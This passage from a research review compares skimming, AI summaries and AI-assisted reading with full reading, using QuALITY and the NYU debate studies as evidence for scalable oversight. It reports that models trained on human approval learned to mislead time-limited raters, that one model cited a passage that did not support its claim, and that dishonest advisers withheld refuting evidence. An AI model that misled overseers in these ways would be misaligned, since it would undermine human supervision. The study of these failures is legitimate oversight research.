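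Participants could see only the first four lines unless they clicked to expand the summary, which they did about once per search on average. One said they had not noticed it. Fifteen of the 30 preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without and seven had no preference. Nobody checked whether the bookmarked papers were relevant, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence, if real, was justified.

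Before the experiment, three of the researchers checked summaries for ten queries against the titles, abstracts and keywords of the results. They judged five of GPT-4o mini's summaries correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. For Llama 4 Scout, an open model, they judged two correct and eight partly correct. GPT-4o mini sometimes left out a result or guessed at a connection to the query, while Llama sometimes cited the wrong study number. Ten queries are too few for a reliable error rate, since five correct out of ten is compatible with a true rate of correct summaries from about 19% to 81%. But the errors show that the summaries carried a risk that copied sentences mostly avoid. Schott and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Spatharioti and others in which people who searched with a language model finished sooner, but were less accurate on hard items when the model gave wrong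 facts.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries of product reviews with the reviews themselves. They asked 278 American adults, recruited online, to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants saw the Amazon description, then either the AI summary or the reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it. The researchers reversed the tone of some of the real Amazon summaries but kept their structure, so that a favourable summary could be paired with unfavourable reviews.

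AI summaries and reviews both changed people's opinions, and negative summaries changed them more than positive ones. The researchers had predicted that summaries would have more influence than reviews, but participants sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted. The order made the biggest difference. Summaries had more influence when they came first, whereas reviews had about the same influence in either position and could reverse an opinion that participants had already formed from a summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their judgment more.

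The purchases were imaginary, and participants judged quickly, completing twelve rounds of reading and rating in about ten minutes. The design shows how far a summary can sway people, but not how often real summaries depart from the reviews, because the researchers themselves created the sharpest conflicts between the two. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) gives some indication of how often this happens, from models' summaries of Amazon reviews and media interviews. The Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo changed the framing of the original in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%.

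A summary can also influence people who have the underlying material in front of them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw a page with an AI summary with a control group who saw no summary. The summary affected attitudes even though it added no substantive information that the control group lacked. Reading times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers doubt that extra time with the material explains the effect. Wang and colleagues cite a study of social media discussions by Govers and others in which AI summaries led people to see polarized threads as balanced. Readers may correct such an impression if they go on to the original, as the shoppers often did when they reached the reviews.

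## Skimming for 45 seconds against reading in full: the QuALITY dataset

Researchers who build large question sets for testing software have often written the questions from summaries too. NarrativeQA, a 2018 set about books and film scripts, did so to save labour, and more than 60% of its questions are "what" or "who" questions. For *QuALITY* (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had every writer read the whole text first. They then tried each question on two groups of readers, one with 45 seconds to consult the text and one with no time limit. They wanted a hard test for language models, but the human scores can also be used to compare hurried with careful reading on thousands of questions.

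### Writing the questions

The dataset has 381 texts: 285 stories from Project Gutenberg (a free online library), 66 articles from *Slate* magazine and 30 other pieces of non-fiction. Most of the stories are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which Pang and colleagues estimate takes about 25 minutes to read. They capped texts at 6,000 words and shortened about 40% of the stories to fit, so even the careful readers sometimes saw only part of a story.

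Twenty-two freelancers wrote the questions, and most of them had degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Two of them worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Pang and colleagues suggested asking about characters' motives, the causes of events or the lesson of a text. In a sample of 500 questions, about a third asked for the best description of a person or situation, 31% asked for a reason and 28% called for interpretation. Only about 2% asked for a number and 2% for a place.

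One of the hard questions asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it. Searching for "Chevrolet" would lead a reader to the advertisement, but a reader who stopped at her first reaction could easily choose the wrong answer. Searching for words from the options wouldn't help much either. A program that always picked the option that shared the most words with the text scored 26.6%, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

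### The two checks

Pang and colleagues recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave 148 people a reading test, and the 45 who passed could work on both checks.

In the timed check, five readers answered each question. Each reader first studied the question and its options, without the text, for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, and they could skim it or search it for keywords. It then disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. An unanswered question counted as wrong. At the average reading speed Brysbaert found, 40 seconds is enough to read about 160 words, or 3% to 4% of a typical text.

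One in ten questions was a "catch question", which Pang and colleagues wrote themselves to make sure readers were trying. It might ask who spoke a particular line, which a reader could find with a single search.

In the untimed check, readers read the whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also rated each question's clarity, estimated how much of the text was needed to answer it and named the most tempting wrong option. Each question had three readers, or five if Pang and colleagues had set it aside for evaluating models. The gold answer was the majority choice among these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, dropping those that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

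Pang and colleagues estimated human accuracy by having three new readers answer each of 367 questions on 20 texts, with no time limit, and scoring the majority answer.

| Readers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timed, individual answers | Writers' questions, first round | 39.5% |
| Timed, individual answers | Writers' questions, all rounds | 48.2% |
| Timed, individual answers | Writers' questions, last round | 58.4% |
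| Timed, individual answers | Catch questions | 83.8% |
| Untimed, individual answers | All rounds | 91.2% |
| New untimed readers, majority of three | Sample of 367 | 93.5% |
| New untimed readers, majority of three | Hard questions in the sample | 89.1% |
| New untimed readers, majority of three | Easy questions in the sample | 97.0% |

### How much 45 seconds preserved

Individual readers scored 23.2 points above the guess rate when timed and 66.2 points above it when untimed, so hurried reading kept about 35% of the gain from reading in full. The untimed readers' 91.2% is slightly too high because their own votes helped set the gold answers. The 93.5% is also too high for a single reader, since it comes from a majority vote of three, which corrects some individual mistakes. If the three made their mistakes independently, each would have to be right about 85% of the time to produce that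 score. Using 85% as the untimed score would raise the share kept to 39%.

The timed readers improved with practice. Measured against the same 91.2%, they kept 22% of the gain in the first of six rounds and 50% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the readers developed better ways of searching. Removing the weakest readers may also have helped, since they dropped 11 people for low accuracy, mostly early in the project. Either way, a study that uses newcomers to timed reading will probably find a larger loss than one that uses practised readers.

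The time saved also depends on how many questions a person has. For a single question, 45 seconds of skimming replaces about 25 minutes of reading. But the untimed readers spread their reading over 20 questions, so each answer took them two and a half to three minutes, including the ratings. A timed question took a little over a minute, including the time to study the options. Per minute, untimed readers therefore gained at least as many correct answers above the guess rate as timed readers did.

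Nobody in these checks answered without the text, so it is unclear how much skimming helped the timed readers. A language model given only the questions and options scored 43.3%, close to the timed readers' 48.2%. However, it had trained on about 2,500 QuALITY questions and a large set of school exam questions, so it could have learned the question writers' habits. People without that training would probably have scored lower than the model if they had also answered without the text.

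### What "half the questions" means

Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of its timed readers got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions (49.9%) are hard. They write in the abstract that "only half of the questions are answerable by annotators working under tight time constraints". This half is the share of questions that most timed readers got right, but it is easy to misread as the accuracy of a single timed reader.

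A question counts as hard if at most two of the five readers answered it correctly, and as easy otherwise. The same split between hard and easy questions could therefore arise from very different levels of accuracy. Average accuracy would have been 30% if nobody had answered any hard question correctly and exactly three readers had answered each easy one correctly. It would have been 70% if two readers had answered each hard question correctly and all five had answered each easy one correctly. The share of hard questions and the measured average accuracy are both close to 50%, but the first does not imply the second.

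With only five timed readers per question, chance also affects which questions are labeled hard. If all the questions were equally difficult and every timed reader had a 48.2% chance of answering each one correctly, about 53% would still be labeled hard. The label carries some information, because the new untimed readers did worse on hard questions, and so did the model that never saw the text (38.2%, compared with 43.3% on all questions). But many questions must have been labeled hard because their five readers were unlucky. A fresh group with 45 seconds would probably do better on the hard questions than the original readers, who by definition got at most 40% of them right. Pang and colleagues go too far when they describe the hard questions as "unanswerable" under time pressure.

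### Questions written to defeat skimmers

The writers had a financial incentive to write questions that skimmers would get wrong. They earned $12.50 for each text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions: most untimed readers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most timed readers got it wrong. On average, 4.2 out of ten questions earned the bonus, which raised the writers' pay by 40%. After each round, the writers also learned how readers had done and which wrong options had been most tempting. Pang and colleagues dropped two writers whose questions too often fell short.

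QuALITY overstates what a hurried reader loses on typical questions, because its writers had a bonus for outwitting hurried readers. The kind of question matters a lot, since the same readers correctly answered 83.8% of the catch questions, which a quick search could usually settle. Discarding the unclear questions widened the gap further, because it removed the ones that careful readers were most likely to miss. We can't calculate the size of the overstatement, because no writers worked without the bonus.

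The share of hard questions also varied with the type of text, from 54.7% for Gutenberg stories to 40.0% for *Slate* and 26.2% for the other non-fiction. Stories supplied three quarters of the questions, so the overall result is mostly about science fiction. Non-fiction may be easier to skim because it tends to state its point openly, as the newspaper articles in SUMMAC did. It may also be harder to write difficult questions about. Pang and colleagues tried transcripts of everyday conversations but dropped them because the writers struggled to think of difficult questions. Reports and research papers are closer to the non-fiction, although the 26.2% figure comes from only 30 texts.

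### How much of the text a question needs

Untimed readers rated 81.3% of the hard questions and 73.9% of the easy ones as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. They judged that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones required a third of the text or more. Since they thought most of the hard questions needed less than that, timed readers may have failed mainly because they could not find the right paragraphs in the time allowed.

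These ratings are weak evidence. Readers agreed on them only slightly more than chance, with a median agreement score of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers also gave the ratings after reading the whole text. Someone who already knows the story can point to the decisive paragraph, but someone who saw only that paragraph might not understand why it was decisive.

Pang and colleagues had a program select about 300 words from each text and had language models answer questions from those words alone. The best score on the development questions was 53.6% when the program selected sentences that resembled the question, and 78.3% when it selected sentences that resembled the correct answer. Pang and colleagues conclude that relevant excerpts are not enough. The experiment can't establish whether that is true for people, because the models of 2021 were poor readers, and choosing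 sentences by the correct answer gives some of that answer away. Two later studies at New York University gave human readers excerpts from these texts, with time limits of 90 seconds and five minutes.

### Why studies of supervision adopted it

Researchers who study how people can supervise a more knowledgeable model need questions with reliable answers that a helper can find but a supervisor alone cannot. QuALITY's two checks identify such questions in advance. Pang and colleagues also released the individual timed and untimed answers for all but the test questions, so others can filter the questions by their own criteria. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, which a New York University team published in 2022, used a draft version of the dataset.

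*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the hard questions about science fiction stories to study debate, in which two sides argue for different answers and a reader decides between them. The stories are invented, so a reader who has not seen them cannot answer from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, readers put the chance that a given option was right between 45% and 55% before the arguments began. This also suggests that people got little help from the clues in the wording that the trained model may have used.

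Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend QuALITY for such experiments because a long story offers quotations supporting either side. On some other question sets, they found that models assigned to a wrong answer often conceded. They used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and found clear, and that fewer than half of the timed readers had answered correctly. From each question's four options, they kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also lists plausible wrong answers among the dataset's advantages, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also used the hard questions.

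Scores from these experiments are not directly comparable with those of the original readers, because the guess rate is twice as high and the questions were selected to have a large gap between careful and hurried reading. Khan and colleagues did not test human readers with the full text. They took Pang and colleagues' 89% on hard questions as a lower bound for such readers, because they used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This is plausible, especially with only two options, but the 89% is the score for the majority answer of three readers, and a single reader would probably score lower.

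Time limits are also a concern when models are trained on people's judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that time-limited raters approved more wrong answers from models trained on human approval.

A more basic reservation about QuALITY is that the helpers' advantage over the supervisor is access to the text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a caveat from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this limits how fully experiments can test the benefits that theory predicts for debate. The supervisor in these studies could understand the story after 25 minutes of reading, but someone checking a model's work in a field they do not understand may be unable to judge it even with all the material and plenty of time.

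## Text snippets and opposing arguments under a time limit: two New York University studies

Many of the hurried readers in QuALITY probably failed because they could not find the right paragraphs in time. A person who had read the story, or a language model, could point them there, but either might be mistaken or dishonest. If readers could tell which of two opposing advocates was right, they could use the help without trusting either advocate. In 2022 a New York University group that included several of QuALITY's makers tested this idea. They took questions from the dataset, kept the right answer and one wrong one, and hired writers to argue for each answer.

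The two 2022 studies tested a small version of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. People wrote all the arguments in the studies, as a first step towards training models to write them.

### Ninety seconds with the passage

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (April 2022), the group needed plausible wrong answers to argue for. They picked options that at least three of the five readers had wrongly chosen in QuALITY's 45-second check, or that more than half of the careful readers had named as the most tempting. They dropped questions that had no such option.

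Fourteen freelance writers read the passages. For each answer they defended, they wrote an argument of up to 500 characters, or about 80 words, and picked one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. A writer earned 10 cents each time a reader chose a right answer the writer had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The researchers did not tell the writers which answers were right, but a writer who had read the story could usually work it out. The published set has 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions about 112 passages.

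The readers were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short reading test. They could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked. Then they started a 90-second clock and saw one of three things:

- the passage alone
- the passage with the snippets for both answers
- the passage with the snippets and the arguments for both answers

Clicking on a snippet took the reader to its place in the passage. When the clock ran out, everything disappeared and the reader had 30 seconds to finish answering. Three people answered each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question twice. About one task in ten was a catch question, as in QuALITY. In the conditions with snippets, the researchers made these by attaching material from an unrelated question to the wrong answer. Readers who answered at least five catch questions in a condition got a median of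 88.9% of them right.

### Snippets helped and arguments did not

The appendix gives accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. The figures appear to come from the 194 main readers, not from a smaller pilot group.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
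| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row covers about half of the questions. Weighting each row by its share of the questions gives an overall accuracy of 65% to 69% with the passage alone, about 73% with snippets, and 70% to 71% when readers also had arguments. Guessing would have given 50%.

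Each figure in the top row is based on roughly 2,200 answers, if half of the 1,472 published questions belong there. With that many answers, sampling error could produce a gap of two or three points between conditions. The 5.3-point gain from snippets is larger than that, but the 1.6-point loss from adding arguments could be sampling error. Because the loss appears in all three rows, though, the arguments are unlikely to have helped.

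The snippet results give some support to the use of opposing advocates. Writers who were trying to persuade chose the snippets, and half of the snippets supported wrong answers, yet readers made fewer errors with them than without. The snippets also helped readers quickly find the relevant parts of a text of about 5,000 words. Readers took a median of 69 seconds with the passage alone and 54 seconds with snippets.

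### How readers used the arguments

Readers who also had the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three more than readers with just the snippets. One pair of arguments in the paper is about 165 words long, which would take an average reader about 40 seconds to read. Many readers must have skimmed or skipped the arguments, or read them instead of looking at the passage.

The researchers surveyed workers who had done at least ten tasks in each condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them because they mistrusted them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Readers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

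The length of the arguments did influence readers' choices. For every ten extra words in an argument, readers became 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, relative to how often readers with only the passage chose it. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about the same length, so length did not indicate which answer was correct.

The number of snippets had a stronger effect. Each additional snippet raised an answer's share of the choices by 2.8 points when readers saw only snippets and by 4.2 points when they saw arguments too. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since an answer with more support in the story gives its writer more to quote. But the researchers did not vary the length or number of snippets at random, so their data cannot separate good evidence from padding, which advocates have a reason to add when they are rewarded for winning.

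### How a true quotation can support a false answer

One question about a science fiction story asks for an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

Both writers quoted the line in which the ship's machine tells the passengers, "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." The writer defending the right answer added that the machine gives in when a passenger threatens to kill everyone on board, and that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed out that "masters" is plural, whereas the right answer involves only one master, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

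The quotation is genuine and the point about the plural is correct, but the bounty hunters are purely the writer's guess about who would want unharmed captives. A reader who checked only that the quotation was in the story would have found nothing wrong with either argument. To settle the question, the reader had to check what the argument had added to the quotation, which would have taken seconds with a search of the story for "bounty".

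In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) measured how a single sentence from a passage affects people's answers to questions about it. Ethan Perez was later one of the three lead authors of the 90-second study. People answered four-option English exam questions after reading one sentence from the passage. When another person had picked the sentence to support the right answer, 75% chose that answer, compared with 53% of people who had read none of the passage. When the sentence was picked to support a wrong answer, 30% chose that answer, compared with 16% of people who had read none of the passage. Sentences picked by software had similar effects.

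Quotations therefore helped right answers more than wrong ones, which would explain why snippets for both sides improved accuracy in 2022. But a well-chosen true sentence nearly doubled the number of people who picked a particular wrong answer.

### Five minutes, counter-arguments and the option to abstain

The writers in the 90-second study worked independently, so they didn't answer each other's claims, though doing so is a large part of debate. In October 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, added a round of counter-arguments to the arguments from the earlier study. New freelance writers each received one of those arguments and wrote a reply, with snippets if they wanted.

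On the question about the alien ship, the writer replying to the right side called its argument deceptive and said the masters had set a trap, quoting "like rabbits in a snare!" The writer replying to the wrong side repeated that the story has no bounty hunters and quoted the machine saying that its masters merely wish to question and examine the passengers. This quotation is much better evidence than the line both sides had used, because it states what the masters want.

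Parrish and colleagues also chose their readers more carefully. They hired 32 people through a freelancing site and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Those 16 had spent a median of 73 seconds on the arguments and snippets and 117 seconds on the passage. Parrish and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per judgment to allow for slower readers and harder questions. An average reader covers about 1,200 words in that time, or a quarter of a typical passage.

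Everyone could see the passage and the snippets, and readers in one condition also saw the arguments. Everyone then made a first judgment. At the second stage, readers in the argument condition saw counter-arguments and new snippets, while the others saw only the new snippets. Everyone then judged again.

Readers answered on a seven-point slider that ran from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other, with abstaining in the middle. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents and a fully confident wrong one cost 60 cents. A fully confident answer would therefore earn a reader who was 60% sure only 12 cents on average, but one who was 70% sure would average 24. Parrish and colleagues intended people to abstain when they were less than 60% sure.

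Few readers abstained. In a survey after the pilot, several said they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded better. Several also said they had chosen the option with the more detailed argument, which is consistent with the effect of length in the earlier study. For later rounds, Parrish and colleagues raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and cut the reward for a fully confident right answer to 45 cents, so that answering made sense only for people who were at least 75% sure. They also told readers that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

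The results for the first judgment were as follows. The last column, which leaves out abstentions, follows from the published percentages.

| Reward for abstaining | What readers had besides the passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Lower | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
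| Higher | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Higher | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

With the lower reward, readers who saw arguments were about three points less accurate and were more often confident in a wrong answer. With the higher reward there was no difference. None of the gaps in accuracy was statistically significant. Judging from the figures Parrish and colleagues report, the statistical test on the full slider scale included only 13 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss or gain. Readers with arguments did at least slightly worse in every comparison, so a worthwhile gain is unlikely.

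### What the counter-arguments and the abstentions changed

The counter-arguments made almost no difference. With the lower reward for abstaining, readers who had seen the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. With the higher reward, their share of right answers rose by 4.1 points at the second judgment and their share of wrong answers stayed the same, because some people who had abstained now answered correctly. But right answers also rose by 3.4 points among readers who saw only snippets, again with no increase in wrong ones, so most of the gain seems to have come from a second look at the passage with a few more quotations.

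Paying people more to abstain reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. Among readers without arguments, wrong answers fell by 3.4 points and right answers fell by 11.5. If the questions in the earlier and later rounds were equally hard, about 77% of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. These readers were right 81% of the time overall, so they had only a little sense of when they were likely to be wrong. Among readers with arguments, about 63% of the additional abstentions replaced right answers, so they gave up fewer right answers for each error they avoided.

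Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the questions people leave unanswered. If a more careful reader takes them on, that reader would have to read the full text for a quarter of the questions, and about one in six of the remaining answers would still be wrong. If nobody does, the person relying on the answers loses far more right answers than wrong ones.

### Why the arguments may not have helped

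#### The time limit

The 90-second limit may have affected the results, as some early readers complained that they could not get through the arguments. In the pilot for the 90-second study, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, but their two accounts of the result do not quite agree. In the main discussion, they report "virtually no difference" and say people tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In an appendix, they say accuracy increased with longer limits, most clearly when readers had only the passage.

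Both could be true if accuracy rose a little between 60 and 90 seconds and then slipped. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when the same people were more practised, so some of the increase may come from experience. The effect was small, and most people in the main study answered before the 90 seconds were up.

Pay may have mattered more than the time limit. Readers earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer. The researchers estimated that someone who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds a question would earn $16.40 an hour. At that rate, another 30 seconds is worth about 14 cents. If the extra time raised a reader's chance of being right by ten points, it would add only four cents to their pay on average. Anyone who worked this out would answer quickly under any limit, so the lack of an effect at 120 seconds doesn't rule out that people with a reason to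 read slowly would have benefited more from the arguments. The five-minute study weakens this objection, because its readers also got nothing from the arguments, even though they were a selected group with a generous limit and larger bonuses.

#### Writers with a reason to mislead

Writers earned five times as much for winning with a wrong answer as for winning with a right one in the 90-second study, and nearly four times as much in the five-minute study. The higher pay makes the test harder, but a fair test of debate needs capable people arguing for the wrong answer. Four of the researchers rated the arguments for four passages on a scale of 1 to 10, based on whether the writer could have made a better case. Arguments for right answers averaged 7.5 and those for wrong answers 7.2. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1, respectively. The raters knew which answers were right, and each score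 reflects only a few passages, but the ratings suggest that the wrong side didn't lose because its writers made too little effort.

The raters also noticed two kinds of question. In some, such as the one about the alien ship, one answer is plainly false, and the writer defending it has to lie or take facts out of context. Other questions require interpretation, such as what shows that a space pilot named Si is humble. The right answer is that he does not realize he would be a celebrity in a certain bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch, and the writer defending it quoted a line saying that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward. Readers then have to decide whether preferring money to a watch is a kind of humility, which more quotations would not settle. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension a poor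 setting for debate.

#### Evidence that was already there

The arguments may have had little to add, since readers already had the quotations on which each side relied, and what remained was interpretation by somebody with a motive to mislead. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same with arguments by ChatGPT. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Workers were right 59% of the time with no help and 73% with ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia.

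A single explanation from ChatGPT raised accuracy to 74%, and people spent one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, below the 49% accuracy of people who had no help on the same claims. Si and colleagues then showed explanations for both sides, which they compare to a single-turn debate. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than with the paragraphs. With 16 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

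#### The missing comparisons

Neither New York University study had people read the whole passage before answering, so the share of the gain from full reading that they kept is a guess. Careful readers of QuALITY scored 91% with four answer options. If they had scored the same with two, then in the top row of the 90-second results, people given only the passage would have kept 44% of that gain, those given snippets 57% and those given arguments 53%. Careful readers would probably score higher with only two options, which would lower all three shares. So the snippets closed less than a quarter of the gap between skimming and careful reading.

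Perez and colleagues did make such comparisons in 2019, though their passages averaged only 18 sentences in the exam questions and 12 in a set of dialogues. People who saw about a fifth of the sentences, which software had picked to support each of the competing answers, scored 73.2% on the exam questions and 83.8% on the dialogues, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% for people who saw the full passage. Perez and colleagues describe this as keeping 90% of accuracy. But people with no passage at all scored 52.5% and 43.3%, so the selected sentences gave 69% and 81% of the improvement that the full passages gave. These are also the best results among several methods of picking sentences, so they slightly overstate how well the approach works.

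The main 2022 experiments also had no condition in which readers saw arguments without snippets, or saw snippets or arguments without the passage. Readers made judgments before seeing the passage only in the pilot for the five-minute study. Michael and colleagues, whose group at New York University ran the next experiments, suspect that the arguments would have helped more if the debates had had no fixed length, if readers could have questioned the debaters, and if readers had not had the passage. People who can skim a story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay little attention to the advocates' claims. The timing data fit this explanation for the arguments but not for the snippets, which people did use.

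Debate did better in later experiments, where readers could not read the text themselves. In the study by Michael and colleagues, readers could also question the debaters and ask for more rounds. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser however strictly they filtered out unsure answers, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an advantage over a single adviser for both human and model judges. These results do not contradict the 2022 studies, which tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two advocates are better than one. None of their readers saw the quotations without the arguments, the condition that did best in both 2022 studies.

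## Questioning a model or hearing a debate about a text one has not read

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, November 2022) kept the time limit of the five-minute debate study, published a month earlier, but let readers question a language model instead of giving them written arguments. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, an AI company. They followed a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers are used only to check the results. In this experiment, the ordinary people were hurried readers, and QuALITY's gold answers replaced the experts' answers.

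### Five minutes with a model to question

The story appeared as the first message in a chat window. Readers had five minutes to choose one of four answers and state how confident they were, and could scroll through the story, search it or ask the model about it. Bowman and colleagues told them not to read the story from start to finish and warned them that the model alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

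Five readers each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after each question. The results below cover four of the readers, because the researchers excluded one who scored 89% without the model. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
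|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66.9% | 17 |
| Readers with the model | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four readers with the model, pooled vote | 86.0% | 11 |

QuALITY's untimed readers scored 91.2% individually. Measured against that score, readers without the model got 36% of the gain from reading in full, and readers with the model got 78%.

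Readers did better than the model because they could check its answers. They found it most reliable to ask for a quotation containing the answer and then search the story for it. When the model paraphrased, they searched for a name or object it mentioned, such as a radium gun. They found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints in the text.

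One published chat shows why checking mattered. A reader asked what harm a space patrol captain named Dennis had suffered from a night in the Jovian Chamber, and requested the excerpt that gave the answer. The model replied that the visit had distracted him and let a pirate escape. But the passage it quoted was about a letter from a woman named Marla and did not mention the pirate.

The gain from 48.6% to 76.8% probably overstates how much the model helped. Including the excluded fifth reader would have raised the unaided average to about 57%. That reader may have been very good at skimming, although the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. The other four scored about the same in five minutes as QuALITY's timed readers did in 45 seconds (48.2%). Pang and colleagues had screened those timed readers and given them strong incentives to answer correctly, whereas the readers in this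 study earned an hourly rate whatever they answered. More motivated readers might have scored higher in five minutes without the model.

Seeing the correct answers could have taught readers when to trust the model, and this feedback isn't available for questions whose answers are unknown. The effect seems to have been small, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the model. Bowman and colleagues also ran the experiment on exam questions in subjects such as law and history, with no passage and no time limit. Participants alone and the model alone each scored 57.2%, and together they scored 75.4%.

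The readers' average confidence rose from 38% without the model to 75% with it, close to their actual accuracy. Confidence was less reliable when the four readers' votes were pooled. It reached the maximum of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 88% of those answers were right, which means about eleven errors instead of the one or so that 99% confidence implies.

### Debates that readers judged from quotations

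In Michael and colleagues' study, a reader saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters (about 125 words), including up to 250 characters of quotations. The website highlighted passages copied word for word from the story, so the reader knew they were genuine.

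After each round, the reader could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. There was no time limit, but the reader lost points for each extra round. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the reader questioned a single adviser who had read the story. The adviser defended the right answer in about half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater. The researchers intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training a model on human approval.

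Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as readers. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

Readers were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Nobody answered without hearing arguments, but most readers started out close to 50-50, so chance is a reasonable baseline. Some of the questions were faulty, and the researchers used the debaters' ratings of the answers marked correct to estimate that a perfect reader would score about 92.5%. Debate therefore gave readers 80% of a perfect reader's gain over chance, and consultancy gave them 56%.

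The 10-point advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the p-value stays just under 0.05 when the researchers allow for differences in skill between readers. Consultancy sessions began four months after the debates, so the two groups of sessions involved partly different people at different stages of practice.

#### How little of the story readers saw

Debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 170 words. That is much shorter than the 10% summaries in SUMMAC, although the debaters chose their extracts to settle a single question. Advisers in consultancies revealed 5.8%, yet their readers were less accurate. An adviser defending a wrong answer could leave out the passage that refuted it, and there was no opponent to show that passage to the reader. In 52% of the consultancies that readers got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest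 adviser.

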